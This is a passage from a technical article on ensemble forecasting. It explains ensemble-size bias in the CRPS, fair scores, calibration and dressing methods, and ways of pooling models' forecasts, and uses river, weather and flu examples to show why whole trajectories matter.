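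Members from the same network share its errors, so the members of an ensemble built from 29 networks may not be exchangeable. Mahesh and colleagues tested this by measuring the ratio σ/τ for five variables ten days ahead, where σ is the standard deviation of the networks' average forecasts and τ is the standard deviation of members within one network. They treated a ratio below 1 as a sign of exchangeability.

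This cut-off is generous. Even at a ratio of 0.2, where one network's members look much like another's, the average of all 7,424 members is only about as precise as the average of 690 independent draws, each from a new network. At a ratio of 1, it is about as precise as the average of 58 such draws. Precision is lost because the average depends on which 29 networks the researchers happened to train. This loss disappears for a user who only wants the average of these particular networks, since each supplies exactly 256 members.

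### How the CRPS depends on ensemble size

Ensemble size also affects the scores that forecasters use to compare systems. The continuous ranked probability score of a distribution F, when the outcome is y, is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for values of x at or above the outcome and 0 below it. The score has the same units as the forecast quantity, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. It can also be written with pairs of draws:

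CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so an honest admission of uncertainty is not scored as if it were pure error.

The usual method for an ensemble is to replace F with the members. On day 1 of the river example, the members are 20, 25, 30, 55 and 60. If the flow turns out to be 40, their average distance from it is 16. The average distance between two members, taken over all 25 ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, is 17.6. The *raw* score is 16 minus half of 17.6, or 7.2, and the integral gives the same answer.

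The five picks in which a member is paired with itself cause a bias. They always contribute a distance of zero, so the average over all M² picks is too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, proved that the raw score therefore exceeds the score of an infinite ensemble by

E|X − X′| / (2M)

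on average. The proof requires only that the members be exchangeable, with X and X′ as two different members. If the members are independent draws from F, the score of the infinite ensemble is the score of F.

In a reliable ensemble, the outcome is on average as far from a member as two members are from each other. The expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the underlying distribution F is then ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The expected raw score of an ensemble with M members is 1 + 1/M times as large, which is 20% worse for five members and 2% worse for 50. The squared error of the ensemble mean is also 1 + 1/M times the members' variance on average.

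A skillful forecast can score worse than a crude one because its ensemble is small. Suppose a five-member seasonal ensemble comes from a reliable distribution whose CRPS is 15% better than that of the long-run climate. The ensemble's raw score will still be 2% worse than the climate's, because the climate distribution is known from many past years and has no small-sample penalty. A fairer baseline is five random draws from the climate.

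Leutbecher used the same factor to estimate how changing the size of ECMWF's ensemble would affect the CRPS. Going from 50 members to 100 would improve it by 1%, and cutting to 20 would worsen it by 3%. The relation held reasonably well for ECMWF's forecasts of the upper atmosphere outside the tropics, with up to 200 members, even though those forecasts are not perfectly reliable. Scores for quantiles in the tails are considerably more sensitive to ensemble size.

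The huge ensemble's results fit this account. Its CRPS was less than about 5% better than that of a 58-member version of the same system. But the huge ensemble did about 20% better on a score that considers only outcomes above a high threshold and compares only the part of the forecast above it. In the Shreveport forecast, that part of the distribution came from only 10 of the 58 members. Because this score ignores false alarms, a forecaster could improve it by exaggerating extremes. Mahesh and colleagues argue that the huge ensemble did not exaggerate them, because its other scores did not get worse.

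### Fair scores

The bias in the raw score matters because it changes which ensemble scores best, rather than adding the same constant to every score. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014) gives the example of a single member that forecasts whether an event with a probability of 25% will happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A member drawn at random from the true distribution forecasts the event a quarter of the time and scores 0.375 on average. A member that never forecasts the event averages 0.25, which is a better score, even though it gives the event zero probability.

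Adding members weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. A forecaster gets the best average Brier score for this event by drawing members from a distribution that gives it a probability of 0% if there are two members, 17% if there are four and 21% if there are eight.

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds, so it has the same problem. If the outcome comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the raw CRPS is best when the members come from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four, 0.79 for eight and 0.96 for 50. The distortion therefore mainly affects researchers, who often test models and train neural networks with only a handful of members.

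The remedy is to leave out the pairs in which a member meets itself, and divide by M(M − 1) instead of M²:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xₖ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σ |xₖ − xₗ|, summing over k ≠ l.

In the river example, the average distance between two different members is 22, so the fair score is 16 − 22/2 = 5. When the members are independent draws from F, the expected fair score equals the score of F for any M ≥ 2. A forecaster whose members are random draws therefore gets the best average score by drawing them from the outcome's distribution, which is Ferro's definition of fairness. A single member has no useful fair score.

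The choice of score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, a 2014 study of a score based on the logarithm of the forecast density, argues for correcting the bias when systems have different numbers of members or when the evaluator is interested in the underlying distribution. The scoringrules package uses the uncorrected score by default because decision makers usually have only the members.

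WeatherNext 3 issues 64 members and ECMWF issues 50, so if both systems were reliable and equally skilful, WeatherNext 3's raw CRPS would be about 0.4% better. A developer comparing the two models would want to remove that advantage, but a user who receives all 64 members benefits from it, so the raw score is a reasonable measure of the product as issued.

### Random draws or chosen points

Ferro explains that, for any score and any belief about the outcome, some particular set of values has the best expected score, so a forecaster free to choose would issue that set every time instead of random draws. For the raw CRPS, the best M values are the quantiles at levels (i − ½)/M, a result that Ferro credits to Bröcker. With five members, these are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles.

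The table shows the expected scores when the outcome comes from a standard normal distribution.

| Forecast | Raw CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Five random draws from it | 0.677 | 0.564 |
| Its five evenly placed quantiles | 0.578 | 0.455 |

On the raw score, the five quantiles do about as well as 40 random draws. They summarize one distribution better than five random values, which can bunch together. But the fair score doesn't apply to the quantiles, because under it they would appear better than the true distribution, and no forecast of this outcome can be better than that.

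The fair score works only because a forecaster who draws members at random can't arrange them around the outcome. A forecaster who issues the same two temperatures every time, −1,000°C and 1,000°C, always gets a perfect fair score of zero. The outcome always lies between them, so their average distance from it is 1,000°C, and the score subtracts half the distance between them, which is also 1,000°C. Two independent draws from an equally wide distribution would often land on the same side of the outcome and score very badly.

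*Stratified sampling* is a compromise between random draws and chosen points. For one quantity, the forecaster divides the distribution into M equally likely strips and draws one value at random from each. With 50 members and an event of probability 11% at the cold end, the first five strips always contain the event and the sixth contains it half the time. The share of members with the event is 10% or 12%, so the error is 1 point, while the standard error for independent draws is 4.4 points. With 32 strips, the standard error for an event at one end of the distribution is never more than 1.6 points. Achieving that standard error for a 10% probability would take about 370 independent draws.

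The gain is harder to get for trajectories, since a model typically needs many random numbers to generate one path. Dividing the range of each of ten random numbers into just two strips already gives 1,024 combinations, so a small ensemble can't cover them all evenly. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found stratification useful in *PathFM*, a time-series foundation model that turns random noise into complete future paths in one or two passes through a network. They stratify the noise so that a small set of paths covers the possibilities more evenly, and they report that this reduces the error in the marginal distribution at each date.

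Stratified members are not independent, because once one member falls in a strip, no other member can. This causes a problem for the fair score. Yao and colleagues avoid it by calculating the score from eight independent draws during training and stratifying only when the model issues forecasts.

Tests of reliability also need adjusting for stratified members. When an ensemble forecasts one quantity with 32 stratified members from the right distribution, the outcome falls outside the members' range 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.1% for independent draws. The two end bars of the rank histogram are then half the height of the others, and a tester who expected a flat histogram might wrongly conclude that the ensemble had too much spread.

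### Calibration that ties members together

Members can also lose their independence after the forecast, when someone corrects them. Forecasters often use past errors to adjust an ensemble's centre and spread. A common linear method replaces each member x with

a + b·m + c·(x − m),

where m is the mean of the members, a corrects a constant bias, b shrinks or stretches the mean, and c shrinks or stretches each member's distance from it. Since every corrected member depends on m, each one now depends on all the others.

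Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, worked out the effect of choosing b and c to minimise the CRPS. In this example, each day has a predictable signal with variance 1, to which the outcome and every member add their own independent noise, also with variance 1. The ensemble is already perfectly reliable, so a good method should leave it unchanged, with b and c equal to 1.

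The table describes M members corrected with the best values of b and c for that M. The spread–error ratio is another name for the spread–skill ratio, and the variance ratio is the members' long-run variance divided by the outcome's.

| Members used for fitting | Raw CRPS: spread–error ratio | Raw CRPS: variance ratio | Fair CRPS: spread–error ratio | Fair CRPS: variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
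| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Fitting the ensemble to either score makes it worse, and with few members the fair score does more harm. Three members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero, so any two of them have a correlation of −0.5, and the members lie further apart than independent draws with the same spread would. The fair score, which is better when lower, subtracts half the average distance between members, so stretching the deviations improves it. The best score comes from multiplying the deviations by c = 2.37. This lowers the expected fair score from 0.564, the score of the true distribution, to 0.446, but makes the forecast worse.

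The result is similar when the ensemble does need correcting. If the members' noise has half the standard deviation it should, the right value of c is 2. With ten members, minimising the raw score gives 1.93 and minimising the fair score gives 2.39. Roberts concludes that the raw score may be an acceptable compromise for fairly predictable quantities, but that neither score works well when the signal is weak, as it is in forecasts several weeks ahead.

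Roberts then tested whether a neural network would exploit the same weakness. The test used ECMWF forecasts of weekly average temperature up to six weeks ahead, with nine members and 3,120 starting dates between 1959 and 2023. Roberts trained two networks with almost the same structure to minimise the fair CRPS on the forecasts from 1959 to 2017. The *ensemble transformer* adjusts each member after comparing it with the others. The *trajectory transformer* processes each member separately but compares the different weeks of that member's forecast.

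For 2021 to 2023, the ensemble transformer trained on nine members had a slightly better fair CRPS than the trajectory transformer, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. When Roberts trained the ensemble transformer on three members, its fair CRPS looked much better, but its spread was 2.8 times its error, and both spread and error were about ten times as large as in the uncorrected forecasts. The trajectory transformer gave nearly the same results with three members as with nine, and its spread closely matched its error.

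Roberts also applied the networks trained on nine members to forecasts with 100. For departures from the usual temperature for the time of year, the ensemble transformer appeared to improve the nine-member forecasts for weeks 2 to 6, but its 100-member forecasts seemed worse than the uncorrected ones. The trajectory transformer performed about equally well with nine members and with 100.

The 100-member test covers only 24 starting dates, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but its result agrees with the calculation for the linear method. The trajectory transformer was modestly successful as a correction method. Most of its benefit came from removing average biases, and it made the week 1 forecasts slightly worse once Roberts had allowed for those biases. Roberts presents it as evidence that a correction can be independent of ensemble size, and advises anyone who reports a CRPS for corrected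 members to check the members' reliability separately.

The score can be adapted to dependence between members only in some cases. Ferro derived a fair version of the Brier score for members with a known, constant correlation, and showed that no useful fair score exists for some other kinds of dependence. Forecasters rarely know the correlation, and estimating it from the ensemble under test makes the score unfair again.

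## Building a full distribution from the members

The correction methods that Roberts tested adjust the ensemble members and return a new set of members. Many users need a full distribution instead, to find the probability of a value that no member reached or the level that the outcome has a 1% chance of exceeding.

The simplest choice is the *empirical distribution function*, which gives each of the M members a weight of 1/M:

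F̂(x) = (number of members at or below x) / M.

The empirical distribution function doesn't require the forecaster to choose a shape for the distribution. Its graph is a staircase. On day 1 of the river example, it rises by one fifth at each member's value: 20, 25, 30, 55 and 60.

Like any count of members, the staircase gives only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, and it assigns none to values between or beyond the members. To fill in the gaps and tails, a forecaster has to assume a shape for the distribution or learn one from past errors.

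### A curve on every member

*Dressing* an ensemble means replacing each member with a small probability curve, called a kernel, and averaging the curves. Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, write the density as

p(y) = (1/M) Σ (1/σ) K((y − a·xₖ − ω)/σ),

where K is usually a standard normal density, σ is the width of each curve, a stretches the ensemble and ω shifts it. In the simplest version a is 1 and ω is 0, so each curve sits on its member. With σ = 5 in the river example, the chance of a flow between 35 and 50 rises from zero to 7%, and the chance of a flow above 60 rises from zero to 13%.

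The mean of the dressed distribution is *a* times the members' mean, plus ω. Its variance is σ² plus *a*² times the members' variance. If *a* is 1, dressing always widens the forecast, which helps when the members are too close together and does harm when they are already too far apart.

Statisticians have rules for choosing σ from the members alone. With 51 members, the rule that Bröcker and Smith start from makes each curve about a quarter as wide as the members' spread. Such rules estimate the distribution the members came from, but a user wants the distribution of the outcome given the members. The two differ whenever the ensemble is unreliable, so Bröcker and Smith choose σ by testing values on past forecasts and outcomes.

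They judge it by the *Ignorance score*, the negative logarithm of the density at the observed value. The staircase has no density, so this score can't be applied to it directly.

### Errors of the best member

A forecaster could dress each member with the typical error of a single forecast, but that would count some of the uncertainty twice, because the differences between members already represent part of it. Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, proposed using the errors of the *best member* instead:

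1. For each past forecast, find the member that came closest to what happened.
2. Store the difference between that member and the outcome.
3. Add randomly chosen stored errors to every member of a new forecast.

The choice of best member should depend on more than the value the user wants to forecast. Among 51 temperature forecasts for Thursday, one will probably be almost exactly right by luck, even if it was wrong all week. Its tiny error would make the curves too narrow. Roulston and Smith therefore compared whole trajectories. For London's Heathrow airport, they measured how often adding one more date to the comparison changed which member was best. This share fell quickly as the trajectories lengthened to four days, then settled at just over 20%. They used the full ten-day trajectories.

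They collected errors from ECMWF's 51-member temperature forecasts for Heathrow, Tromsø, Frankfurt and Warsaw in 1999 and tested the method on forecasts from 2000. For comparison, they dressed ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast with its own past errors. The dressed ensemble was better at all four stations beyond four days. At about six days, its advantage in Ignorance was equivalent to putting about 15% more probability on the observed outcome at Tromsø and over 40% more at Heathrow. When they chose the best member from the day 4 temperature alone, most of the dressed ensembles did worse on day 4 than the dressed single forecast.

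The method doesn't guarantee the right spread. Wang and Bishop (2005), in *Improvement of ensemble reliability with a new dressing kernel*, corrected this for ensembles with too little spread by constraining the added errors so that the total variance is correct. Fortin and Favre, in *Taking into account the rank of a member within the ensemble*, point out that no such correction can help an ensemble with too much spread, since adding independent noise can only increase the variance.

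They also dispute that exchangeable members should all get the same curve. Each member is equally likely to be the best before anyone sees the forecast, but not once the members are sorted. If an ensemble has too little spread, the outcome often falls outside it, so the highest and lowest members are best more often than those in the middle. The size of the error a member can have when it is best also varies. In the river example, if only day 1 counts, the member at 25 is closest when the flow is between 22.5 and 27.5, so its error can't exceed 2.5, while the member at 60 is closest for any flow above 57.5, so its error has no upper limit.

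Fortin and Favre give each rank its own weight and its own set of past errors. In simulations with 3 to 20 members, this gave the right variance whether the original spread was too small or too large. Wang and Bishop's correction also gave the right variance when the spread was too small, but its tails were much heavier than those of the outcomes, so it would have exaggerated the risk of extremes. Treating ranks separately requires more data, because with 50 members, a year of daily forecasts provides an average of only about seven errors per rank.

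### Bayesian model averaging

*Bayesian model averaging* weights each member's curve by the member's chance of being the best, and estimates the weights and widths together from past forecasts. Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting, in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, first correct each member's bias with a regression on recent forecasts. They then choose the weights and widths that make the observed outcomes most probable, using an algorithm that alternates between two steps until the values settle. The first step uses the current weights and widths to calculate the probability that each member was the best in each past case, rather than picking one best member. The second step sets each weight to the member's average probability across the past cases and refits the widths.

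For exchangeable members, the forecaster fits a shared width and bias correction, and keeps the weights equal by averaging them within each exchangeable group at every round of fitting.

Fraley and colleagues tested the method on two University of Washington ensembles for the Pacific Northwest. One had eight members, each driven by a different global weather model, and the other had 80 exchangeable members. Combining them gives 88 members but only nine distinct weights. The ensembles forecast temperature 24 hours ahead at 590 stations in 2007, and each day's correction used the previous 30 days of data. The table gives the average CRPS in degrees Celsius over 106,333 forecasts.

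| Ensemble | Raw members | After Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 8 members, different global models | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| 80 exchangeable members | 2.84 | 1.76 |
| All 88 members | 2.64 | 1.48 |

The raw combination was worse than the eight members alone, because the 80 weaker members outnumbered them. After the correction, the combination was the best of the three. Part of the improvement came from removing biases, which also made the median forecast more accurate. For the 80-member ensemble, the median's average error fell from 3.32°C to 2.49°C.

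When Fraley and colleagues ignored exchangeability and estimated 88 separate weights, the weights of individual members fluctuated from day to day, but the total weight of the 80 members hardly changed. The CRPS was still 1.48. Equal weights saved computation and removed noise from the estimates without improving the forecasts.

### Moving the members before dressing them

In Bayesian model averaging with equal weights, the slope that corrects the mean also determines how the forecast variance responds to the members' variance. Bröcker and Smith's *affine kernel dressing* adjusts the members' mean and their distances from it separately, using the same kind of linear correction that Roberts analysed, and then places a kernel around each corrected member.

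Their five-day temperature forecasts for Heathrow, from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, show the difference. If v is the members' variance on a given day, the two methods gave these forecast variances:

- Bayesian model averaging: 0.17 + 1.0v
- Affine kernel dressing: 1.93 + 0.53v

The lines cross at v = 3.74, almost exactly the average for the period, so both methods gave about the same variance on a typical day. When v was 1, affine dressing gave a variance of 2.46 and Bayesian model averaging gave 1.17. When v was 8, they gave 6.17 and 8.17. Affine dressing scored better, which suggests that the ensemble's spread was informative but varied too much from day to day.

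Bröcker and Smith also mixed in a small share of *climatology*, the distribution of past temperatures at that time of year. The share was 5.1% for ten-day forecasts at Heligoland. The combined density at any temperature is therefore at least 5.1% of the climatological density, which limits how badly the forecast does when the ensemble misses completely. In experiments by Higgins and colleagues, climatology tended to get too little weight at short lead times when the record was short, because a small sample may not include any bad misses.

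Affine dressing had the best Ignorance score at both Heathrow and Heligoland. Its advantage over a single normal curve was larger at Heligoland, where the ensembles stayed further from a normal distribution at long lead times. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Bröcker and Smith mixed climatology into all the dressed forecasts but not into the normal curve.

### One normal curve fitted by regression

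The normal curve in that comparison came from *Gaussian regression*, which uses only the members' mean m and variance s². The forecast is a normal distribution with

mean a + b·m and variance c + d·s².

The forecaster chooses the four numbers that would have given the best forecasts in the past. Bröcker and Smith credit this idea to Jewson and to Gneiting and colleagues, whose versions differ in whether the standard deviation or the variance depends linearly on the spread. For a large, reliable ensemble, a and c would be close to 0 and b and d close to 1. If the spread contained no information about the error, d would be close to 0 and every forecast would have nearly the same variance.

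The method assumes that the outcome is normally distributed given the members' mean and spread, so it ignores every other feature of the ensemble, such as the two clusters of members in the river example. The table compares the staircase with two other distributions, neither corrected with past outcomes.

| Flow on day 1 | Staircase | Normal curve with standard deviation 5 on each member | One normal curve with the members' mean and variance |
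|---|---|---|---|
| Between 35 and 50 | 0% | 7% | 31% |
| 50 or more | 40% | 36% | 26% |
| Above 60 | 0% | 13% | 11% |

The single curve peaks at a flow of 38, well away from any member, and gives a 2% chance of a negative flow. If the gap between the clusters is real, perhaps because a storm will either hit the catchment or miss it, the curve understates the risk of a flood. If the gap arose by chance because there are only five members, the single curve may be the better guess. Past outcomes can show whether such gaps are more often real or due to chance.

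Gaussian regression needs few parameters and often works well for roughly normal quantities. Murphy, Towe and Jonathan (2025), in *Calibration of medium-range metocean forecasts for the North Sea*, applied it to forecasts of wave height, wave period and wind speed up to seven days ahead at one offshore site, with data from May 2022 to September 2023. They used the ensemble's mean and standard deviation rather than individual members because the 50 members were exchangeable. They also added a separate single forecast and a forecast of another quantity, and found no reason to use more than three predictors of the mean.

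The ensemble's wave periods were about 1.1 seconds too long at every lead time, and the regression removed almost all of this bias. An ordinary regression with a constant error variance corrected the mean about as well. Letting the variance depend on the ensemble's spread gave somewhat better forecasts overall, and the spread predicted the size of the errors particularly well for wave height.

Neural networks can replace the mean and variance with summaries learned from data. Murphy and colleagues mention work by Hoehlein and colleagues (2024) on networks whose output does not depend on the order of the members. A simple way to build one is to apply the same function h to every member, average the results, and pass the average to a second function g, which gives the parameters of the forecast distribution:

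parameters = g((1/M) Σ h(xₖ)).

If h(x) is the pair (x, x²), its average over the members determines their mean and variance, so Gaussian regression is a special case. A network that learns h can also respond to other features, such as two clusters of members, if the training data contain enough examples. The developer still has to choose the form of the output distribution, which need not be normal.

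Regression and dressing usually treat each date and place separately, so a forecaster who needs trajectories has to restore the dependence between dates afterwards.

### Simulations that supply their own densities

Dressing adds a probability distribution around each member because a weather model produces only a single value per member. Some simulations already provide a distribution for each draw. A Bayesian statistical model, for example, specifies a density p(y | θₖ) for the outcome under each of the sampled parameter sets θ₁, …, θ_M. Some neural networks generate a path one date at a time and provide a distribution for the next value given each path so far.

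A forecaster could draw one outcome from each density and count, but averaging the densities is better:

p̂(y) = (1/M) Σ p(y | θₖ).

Averaging p(y | θ) over the draws of θ gives an unbiased estimate of the predictive density at every y, because the predictive density is by definition the average of p(y | θ) over the distribution of θ. The model sets the width of each p(y | θ), so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one. Averaging also removes the random error from drawing outcomes.

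Suppose a month's average temperature, measured as a departure from the long-term average, is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1°C, and each day's temperature is normally distributed around the month's average with a standard deviation of 1°C. The chance that a given day is more than 3°C above the long-term average is 1.7%. With 50 independent draws of the monthly average, simulating one day from each and counting the days above 3°C estimates this chance with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Calculating the exact chance for each of the 50 monthly averages and averaging the results gives a standard error of 0.7 points. Counting would need about 350 draws to match that.

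The gain depends on how much of the uncertainty lies within each density. If the monthly average determined the day's temperature almost exactly, the two methods would give nearly the same answer. Errors in the model's curves also carry over to the averaged density, so a model that understates daily variation will produce tails that are too thin.

### Linear pools and averaged quantiles

Averaging densities is also a way to combine forecasts from several models. The *linear pool* averages the models' cumulative probabilities at each value:

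F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + w_N F_N(x),

where the weights add up to 1. It amounts to mixing the models' members in proportion to the weights. Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool too, with one narrow distribution for each member.

*Quantile averaging* instead averages the models' quantiles at each probability level. For example, the combined median is the average of the models' medians, and the combined 90% quantile is the average of their 90% quantiles.

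Suppose one team forecasts next week's cases of a disease with a normal distribution that has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Another team's forecast is normal with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the linear pool has a mean of 110. Its variance is the average of the two variances, 62.5, plus the variance of the two means around 110, which is 100. The total is 162.5, so the standard deviation is about 12.7.

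To average the quantiles, let z be the standard normal quantile at a given level. The teams' quantiles at that level are 100 + 10z and 120 + 5z, and their average is 110 + 7.5z. The combination is therefore a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5.

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Central 90% interval | 87 to 127 | 98 to 122 |
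| Chance of fewer than 90 cases | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Chance of 105 to 115 cases | 20% | 50% |

The pool has two peaks, near 100 and 120, while the quantile average has one at 110, a value neither team thought especially likely. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains that the choice of method depends on why the teams disagree. If they have competing explanations of the epidemic and one of them may be right, the disagreement is real uncertainty, and the linear pool keeps it. If their forecasts are imperfect estimates of the same distribution, the disagreement resembles sampling error, and quantile averaging removes it.

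If every model is reliable but their forecasts differ, the linear pool is too wide. But if each model is overconfident, the extra width can bring the pool closer to reliability.

Howerton and colleagues tested the linear pool and quantile averaging on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different transmission rates, and two of them also assumed that immunity wears off. They then simulated outcomes under ten possible versions of the truth. For total cases over a year, the linear pool had the better CRPS in 84% of the simulated outcomes. The models without waning immunity predicted at most 1,000 cases, while those with it gave a high chance of 1,500 to 2,000. Quantile averaging produced a peak between these two ranges, where few epidemics ended up.

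Waning immunity made little difference to the number of cases in the worst week because the first wave was the largest. Quantile averaging performed best in 54% of all outcomes, and in 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The simulated truth always came from the same family of models as the forecasts, so these figures show how the methods respond to different kinds of disagreement and may not hold for real epidemics.

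### Results from real epidemic forecasts

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, compared the methods on forecasts of weekly US flu hospitalisations from FluSight, a forecasting challenge run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The forecasts came from 42 models, covered the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, and extended up to four weeks ahead. Teams had submitted 23 quantiles for each forecast, so the researchers had to reconstruct each model's distribution before pooling the distributions. They interpolated between the quantiles and assumed a shape for the tails. Normal and lognormal tails gave almost identical scores.

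The main measure was the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The table gives this score as a fraction of a simple baseline forecast's score, so lower is better. The table also gives the share of outcomes inside the 50% and 95% intervals.

| Combination, equal weights | Relative score | Inside 50% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
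| Linear pool | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of the models' quantiles | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of the models' quantiles | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |

Much of the linear pool's lead came from the 2022–23 season, which had an unusually early and large peak. Many models were overconfident around the peak, and the pool's wide intervals covered outcomes that the others missed. In the milder 2021–22 season, the two quantile methods were more dependable. The median of the quantiles also had slightly more accurate point forecasts than the pool over the two seasons. Two individual models clearly beat every combination, but a health agency would have had to identify them in advance.

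The evidence from COVID-19 is also mixed. According to Shandross and colleagues, the main US and European hubs for short-term forecasts used the median of the models' quantiles because it did about as well as a weighted mean and was less sensitive to changes in individual models' performance. For longer-term projections, in which the models tended to be more overconfident, a *trimmed* linear pool did best. This pool drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value and averages the rest, so one extreme model has less influence. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with a much higher transmission rate to their simulations of the worst week, trimming improved the pool in 69% of outcomes, though quantile averaging still did best in most cases.

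## What whole trajectories show that date-by-date distributions cannot

Dressing, regression and quantile averaging usually produce a separate distribution for each date. That is enough to forecast how high a river will be on Thursday. Forecasting how high it will get this week also requires knowing which values on Thursday go with which values on Friday, and even perfect distributions for each day would not contain that information.

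### Why the daily distributions leave the joint one open

Sklar's theorem splits any joint distribution into its marginal distributions and a copula:

F(y₁, …, y_h) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_h(y_h)).

Here F_k is the cumulative distribution on date k, so F_k(y_k) is the *rank* of the value y_k, a number between 0 and 1. A value at the 90% quantile has rank 0.9. The copula C is the joint distribution of the ranks. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution, so the marginals alone give no grounds for preferring one copula to another.

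Perez-Diaz and colleagues use this to prove that marginal distributions are not enough to answer questions about whole paths. The table illustrates why with a two-day example. It lists three copulas and the probability under each that the flow is above its median on at least one day.

| Ranks on the two days | C(u₁, u₂) | Both days below their medians | At least one day above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | u₁u₂ | 25% | 75% |
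| Always equal | min(u₁, u₂) | 50% | 50% |
| Always opposite | max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0) | 0% | 100% |

Each day's distribution is the same in all three rows. A forecaster can also mix the last two copulas, using equal ranks with probability λ and opposite ranks otherwise. The chance of at least one day above its median is then 1 − λ/2, which ranges from 50% to 100%. Infinitely many joint distributions therefore have the same marginals but give this event different probabilities.

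Some quantities don't depend on the copula. The expected total over a week is the sum of the daily means, and the expected number of days above a threshold is the sum of the daily probabilities of exceeding it.

### The river example with its days recombined

In the river example, the daily chances of a flow of at least 50 were 40%, 40% and 20%. The next table keeps each day's five values and changes only how they combine into trajectories. In the "equal ranks" column, one trajectory joins the lowest values from all three days, another joins the second lowest, and so on.

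| Question | Members as issued | Independent days | Equal ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 50 on some day | 100% | 71% | 40% |
| Chance of at least 50 on two or more days | 0% | 26% | 40% |
| Average height of the peak | 58 | 51 | 40 |
| Lowest and highest possible total | 110 and 115 | 60 and 180 | 60 and 180 |
| Chance that the total reaches 150 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected number of days at 50 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

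The 71% is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8. The other two figures in the first row are the lowest and highest possible answers. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't be lower than the largest of their separate probabilities or higher than their sum, so the daily distributions alone show only that the answer is between 40% and 100%.

Which column is closest to the truth depends on the weather. If a storm is certain to arrive and only its timing is uncertain, a flood on one day rules out a flood on the others, and the members as issued are right. If it is uncertain whether a wet spell will begin, high flows on different days occur together, and the last column is closer. A town deciding whether to put up flood barriers and the operator of a reservoir that can take only 150 would each act differently in the two cases.

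### Peaks, totals, crossings and durations

With trajectories, all such questions have the same solution. The user computes the quantity separately for each member and treats the results as an ensemble for that quantity. The main cases are:

- The height and date of the peak, such as the highest electricity demand of the week.
- A total or average over a period, such as a portfolio's loss over five trading days.
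- The first date on which a value crosses a threshold, such as the vibration level at which a machine needs to stop.
- The length of time spent above a threshold, such as the number of days on which air pollution breaks a legal limit.

Users who have only marginal distributions often assume that days are independent, which can be badly wrong. If each of seven days has a 10% chance of exceeding a threshold, independence implies a 52% chance that at least one day exceeds it and a one in ten million chance that all seven do. If high values persist, the chance of at least one exceedance could be as low as 10%, and the chance of seven could be as high as 10%. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that assuming independence typically underestimates persistence because real series tend to have runs of high or low values.

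The daily distributions also don't determine the distribution of a total. Suppose demand on each of seven days has a standard deviation of 10. The total then has a standard deviation of 26 if the days are independent, and 70 if demand always falls at the same quantile of each day's distribution. A planner who adds up the daily 90% quantiles is in effect assuming the second case, and will usually stock too much.

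Flu forecasters have long had to answer questions of this kind. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2014) forecast the 2013–14 US season for a competition run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers wanted the season's onset, peak week, peak height and duration, measured by the share of doctors' visits that were for flu-like illness. Onset was the first of at least three consecutive weeks above a baseline, which was 2% nationally. If each of three weeks has a 50% chance of being above the baseline, the chance that all three are could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so the weekly distributions alone do not determine it.

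Brooks and colleagues built possible seasons by taking the curve of a past season and randomly changing its peak height, peak week and pace. They weighted each curve by how well it matched the season so far and added random noise for the remaining weeks. They then computed all four quantities on each curve, which gave a weighted distribution for each quantity. They used the observed values for past weeks, so no curve could have a peak lower than one already seen.

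### Putting dependence back after a correction

Forecasters who correct each date separately need a way to restore trajectories afterwards. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, describe a procedure that borrows the copula of the raw ensemble:

1. Run the model to get M raw members.
2. Correct the distribution for each date, place and variable separately.
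3. Take M values from each corrected distribution.
4. Arrange those values in the rank order of the raw members.

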